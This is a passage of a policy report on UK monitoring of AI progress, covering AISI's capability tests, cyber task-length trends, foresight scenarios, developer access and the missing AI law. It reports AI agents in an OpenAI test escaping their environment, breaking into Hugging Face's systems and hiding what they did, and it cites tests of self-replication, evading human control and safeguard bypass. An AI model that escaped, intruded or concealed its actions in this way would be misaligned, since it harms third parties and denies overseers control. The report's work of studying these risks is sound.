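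Much of the difference comes from AISI running its own tests, for which it hired researchers from leading AI companies. Jack Clark had ruled out privileged access for government monitors two years earlier, but Anthropic, which he co-founded, now gave AISI a model to test. He said that he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that AISI moved as quickly as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it had the model. Clark had good reason to be polite about a body that tests his company's products, but his surprise sounds genuine.

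### Did *Future Proof* influence the strategy?

Admirers of *Future Proof* have claimed that it influenced policy at the highest levels, and they cite the strategy's passage on artificial general intelligence. An official could easily have drawn on the report when writing that passage. In two sentences, the strategy mentions technical expertise in government, research infrastructure and the monitoring of AI progress. Ord and colleagues had published costed proposals on all three less than four months earlier. The strategy's words "timely" and "precise" also match their worry about late reactions and their request for metrics.

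An official who had read Whittlestone and Clark could also have written the strategy's passage. Their paper uses the strategy's word, "monitoring", where *Future Proof* has "progress tracking", and it begins with the complaint that AI moves too fast for traditional governance. But it came out only on 31 August, probably too late for the strategy's drafters to use unless they had seen an earlier version.

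Whittlestone worked on both documents and is the best-documented link to the strategy. When CLTR (2021) announced in December that she would become its head of AI policy, it noted that she had advised CDEI and the Office for AI, which published the strategy. The idea could have reached the drafters through her, but it is only an inference that it did, and she could have given the same advice if *Future Proof* had never appeared.

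Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. In a 2023 speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said of AI companies that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". Whittlestone and Clark had said much the same in a working paper two years earlier, but British politicians often use the expression, so the similarity is no reason to trace the speech to the paper.

Official interest in extreme risks also began before *Future Proof*. Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". The Integrated Review had committed the government to building resilience against unlikely catastrophes. Ord had advised several parts of government, including the Government Office for Science, so some officials may have learned his views directly from him. The strategy credits the AI Council with a central role in gathering evidence, and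 singles out the council's January 2021 roadmap.

In a 2022 paper for CSER, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, who worked on *Future Proof*, welcomed the AI strategy's statement on artificial general intelligence as the first of its kind from the government, but did not say that they had brought it about. CSER reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh had met Mordaunt and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Both planned for national emergencies, however, and different officials wrote the AI strategy.

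### Did it lead to AISI?

The case for influence on AISI is weaker. Ritchie and colleagues attribute its creation to the shock of ChatGPT, Sunak's ambitions for Britain and warnings from leading AI companies and scientists. Their account of the years up to the summit does not mention *Future Proof*. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had contributed to the report's AI chapter and would presumably have remembered it if he thought it had mattered. But a short history leaves out a lot, and quiet work inside government leaves little evidence.

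CLTR gives much the same explanation on its website, saying that the government made substantial progress on resilience in the wake of Covid-19 and AI advances "such as ChatGPT". In spring 2024, CLTR's *Our Work* listed continuing advice to DSIT on frontier AI and a round table with the technology secretary, but did not suggest that CLTR had helped to found AISI, a success that a think tank would probably have claimed.

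The taskforce's first few months also make a direct link to the report unlikely. Ministers began with a fund for infrastructure and adoption, which they probably would not have done if they had been acting on a recommendation to monitor AI progress.

*Future Proof* may still have helped by making the idea familiar. Officials who need a policy quickly tend to choose one they have already heard of, and by 2023 CLTR, Whittlestone and Clark had been recommending government monitoring for two years. No public document shows that this happened, and other groups that had argued for government work on AI safety may have helped in the same way.

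The contributors had more visible influence than the report. Anderljung was the lead author of a 2023 paper on "frontier AI regulation", which GovAI's Jess Whittlestone also lists among her publications. According to Ritchie and colleagues, who include Anderljung himself, the term became common that year, and the government adopted "frontier" in the name of its taskforce. Jade Leung, another contributor to the AI chapter, had argued for monitoring AI progress and ended up helping to run it. She became AISI's chief technology officer and later the Prime Minister's AI adviser. But she had also worked at OpenAI, and AISI would probably have wanted to hire her even if she had never worked on *Future Proof*.

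## What does UK monitoring now measure, and what does it miss?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does most of the UK government's visible monitoring of AI progress, focusing on what the most capable models can do. AISI says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. No second edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though AISI has updated some figures in blog posts.

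### What AISI tests

AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. It measures their skill in cyber security, chemistry and biology, and carrying out long tasks alone. It also tests whether they have abilities that would help them evade human control, and how well their safeguards against misuse withstand attack.

Most of these results need to be compared with human performance. In biology and chemistry, AISI gave the models and people with doctorates or similar experience the same open-ended questions, more than 280 in each subject. For software and cyber tasks, it estimates how long an expert would take, or how many years of experience the task normally requires.

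| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% |
| Cyber tasks that normally need ten years' experience | No model completed any | First model completed some |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | About 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above |
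| Simplified versions of steps an AI would need to copy itself | Under 5% completed (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Time an expert needed to defeat a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology figure compares models with experts who scored only 38%, because AISI made the questions hard. A model that beats their score by 60% still gets only about 61%. The safeguards figure compares just two models. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and some recent ones failed against simple, publicly available methods.

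AISI also runs trials with people, which are slower than tests but give ministers better evidence of risk. In one trial, non-experts wrote instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with access to a leading model as for those with only the internet.

The report names no models or companies. That may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it rules out the public rankings that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. NIST's face recognition tables, by contrast, name every developer. AISI has since published some results for named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

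### The cyber series

The closest thing the AI Security Institute (AISI) has to an inflation rate for AI is its series on the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, using recorded times for just over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time to calculate how quickly this length doubles.

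In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, task length would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and more than an hour and a half at the faster one. After two years, it would reach about two hours at the slower rate and about nine at the faster one.

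Suppose a minister wants new defences in place before AI can reliably do a full working day of an expert's cyber work. At the slower rate, the government has 39 months. At the faster rate it has 23, which is barely enough to consult on a bill and get it through Parliament. So a revision made after three months took 16 months off the time available. (This is arithmetic, not a forecast. AISI itself warns against treating the curve as a law.)

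Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not say by how much because its task set had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable from one year to the next. Without that limit, the models' success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

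The acceleration looks fairly solid. Leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI derived a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software tests by METR, an American non-profit. It is still unclear whether the two newest models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

To test models on longer tasks, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to complete many steps in sequence. In the December 2025 report, models still struggled beyond the first stage of one range. A few months later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished both of AISI's ranges, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. These networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could defeat a well-protected company. AISI then built a harder range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking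 Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two more OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also beat that one.

This last result quickly reached people who could act on it. On 1 December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC cited the test and told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Whittlestone and Clark had asked for this kind of measurement, one whose user is known in advance.

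The AI Security Institute also tracks how long a new ability remains limited to a few companies' models. It found that on cyber tasks, the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, recently performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

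### Scenarios and surveys

The government does most of its horizon scanning for AI elsewhere. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises ministers and runs the government's foresight work. In 2023 it drew up a set of scenarios for 2030, which it published in April 2025. It then updated them with AISI and DSIT in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

For the first set of scenarios, GO-Science chose five big uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It threw out the incoherent ones, and experts voted to cut a shortlist of 13 to five. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Job losses used to be part of adoption, but reviewers thought this confused how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

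The five new scenarios follow three paths. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, though AI still causes much disruption in Open Frontier. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues at its current pace, and the main question is whether people keep their place in most work. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and systems with aims of their own pose severe risks.

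GO-Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty, as Howell did, and argues that more data cannot resolve uncertainty. A department can still use the scenarios to check whether a plan would work in all five. But it can't use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off rather than Slow Burn, and nobody will be able to score them in 2030 the way they could score forecasts from a tournament.

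The argument about uncertainty also seems too strong. The three paths differ in how fast AI improves, which AISI measures. Since the scenarios were published, its cyber results have fit badly with a slowdown, at least in that field. At very little cost, GO-Science could publish a short note every six months on which path the measurements best match.

AISI's research on society is closer to ordinary social science. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Another survey, of nearly 2,500 voters, suggested that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a follow-up experiment, chatbots and internet searches improved people's political knowledge about equally, although AISI notes that other studies have found worse effects. AISI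 has also tracked more than 1,000 tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let the AI move money instead of just reading data.

AISI limits this work to effects closely tied to what models can do, and excludes "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". But the government published a separate assessment of AI and the labour market in January 2026.

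### Compared with the 2021 proposals

UK monitoring now covers some of what *Future Proof* and Whittlestone and Clark asked for:

| What to follow | Coverage in late 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Covered | Repeated AISI tests, some with human baselines |
| Deployment | Partly covered | Surveys and one study of financial tools, but no regular series across sectors |
| Social effects | Partly covered | Research on persuasion, emotional reliance and jobs |
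| Recorded harms | Not visibly covered | No compulsory incident reports |
| Computing power and other inputs | Not visibly covered | Outside estimates |
| Route from finding to decision | Partly covered | Advice through the NCSC and fixes by developers, but no agreed threshold for action |

AISI's monitoring of capabilities goes well beyond either 2021 proposal, since it runs its own tests, often before a model is on sale. Monitoring is weakest where the government would need companies to hand over information. For example, when AISI studied whether larger models are more persuasive, it had to use estimates by the research group Epoch of the computing power used to train commercial models. Despite several proposals in 2023 that developers share such figures with the government, there is no public sign of a standing arrangement to do so.

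AISI tells companies about weaknesses it finds, which they can repair before release, but no published rule links a test result to government action. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk. *Future Proof* didn't define these either, but that mattered less in 2021, when there was no series of measurements to apply a threshold to.

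### Access by consent

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test unreleased models only with their developers' agreement. It signs partnerships with developers, and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite what they had agreed at the Bletchley summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

A more serious interruption came in September 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the episode shows that the UK's best source of information on AI progress depends on a foreign government as well as on private firms.

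Companies also use models internally before anyone outside sees them. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Testing a model shortly before its release would be too late to prevent such an accident. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

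Better access would not solve everything, because GO-Science expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they become more capable.

### The promised law

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. By October 2026 it had not introduced a bill, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers some powers to regulate AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them.

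In September 2025 CLTR warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, and asked for incident reporting and emergency powers. The MPs' committee reached much the same view in November 2026. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reports, a legal right of access to models, and the power to restrict or halt a release. The committee pointed out that under voluntary cooperation, nobody has to act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

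The government's position is unclear. On 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that "We will legislate wherever necessary". The same day, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law in a BBC interview, arguing that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

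Reynolds has a point, because the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, and a company that dislikes a British rule can release its model in Britain late or not at all. AISI would then have less to test, and British hospitals and software firms would go without tools that their competitors abroad were using. A British law also wouldn't stop anyone in the country from downloading an open-weight model published elsewhere. And American companies would probably withhold a model that British law required them to submit if the White House asked them to.

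But this is mainly an argument against compulsory access before release. It is much weaker against incident reporting, because having to disclose something that has already gone wrong gives a company little reason to leave the market. Requiring British operators of AI, such as hospitals and utilities, to report incidents would not depend on American cooperation. It would also supply the record of harms that Whittlestone and Clark wanted in 2021, so it looks like the best place to begin.

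### The three predictions, five years on

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen if governments did not build the capacity to monitor AI. The UK began building some of that capacity in 2023, so only the first two years after the prediction properly test it. The later years show what happens when a government builds part of the capacity.

They expected companies to deploy AI at other people's expense while governments lacked the tools to respond. The Hugging Face break-in fits this fairly well, since it harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test, and British MPs had to ask whether anyone was obliged to report such an incident. One difference is that OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them. The government responded only after the break-in, with plans for a team to handle incidents involving AI agents.

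Whittlestone and Clark's second prediction was that governments would fall further behind industry in their knowledge of AI and pass hurried laws after each surprise. ChatGPT was one such surprise. Since its release, AISI has narrowed the gap in knowledge of what models can do, but probably not of how companies train them or use them internally. The prediction of hurried laws was wrong about Britain, where the government still has not passed the law it promised more than two years ago.

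Finally, they thought that others, most likely industry, would take over measurement. Others did, but many of the most useful figures come from non-profits and research groups such as METR and Epoch, on which AISI itself relies. Governments have also contributed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that safety institutes in several other countries use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Industry still controls the evidence that a particular model is safe to release, and the MPs found that the UK has no independent check on companies' safety claims.
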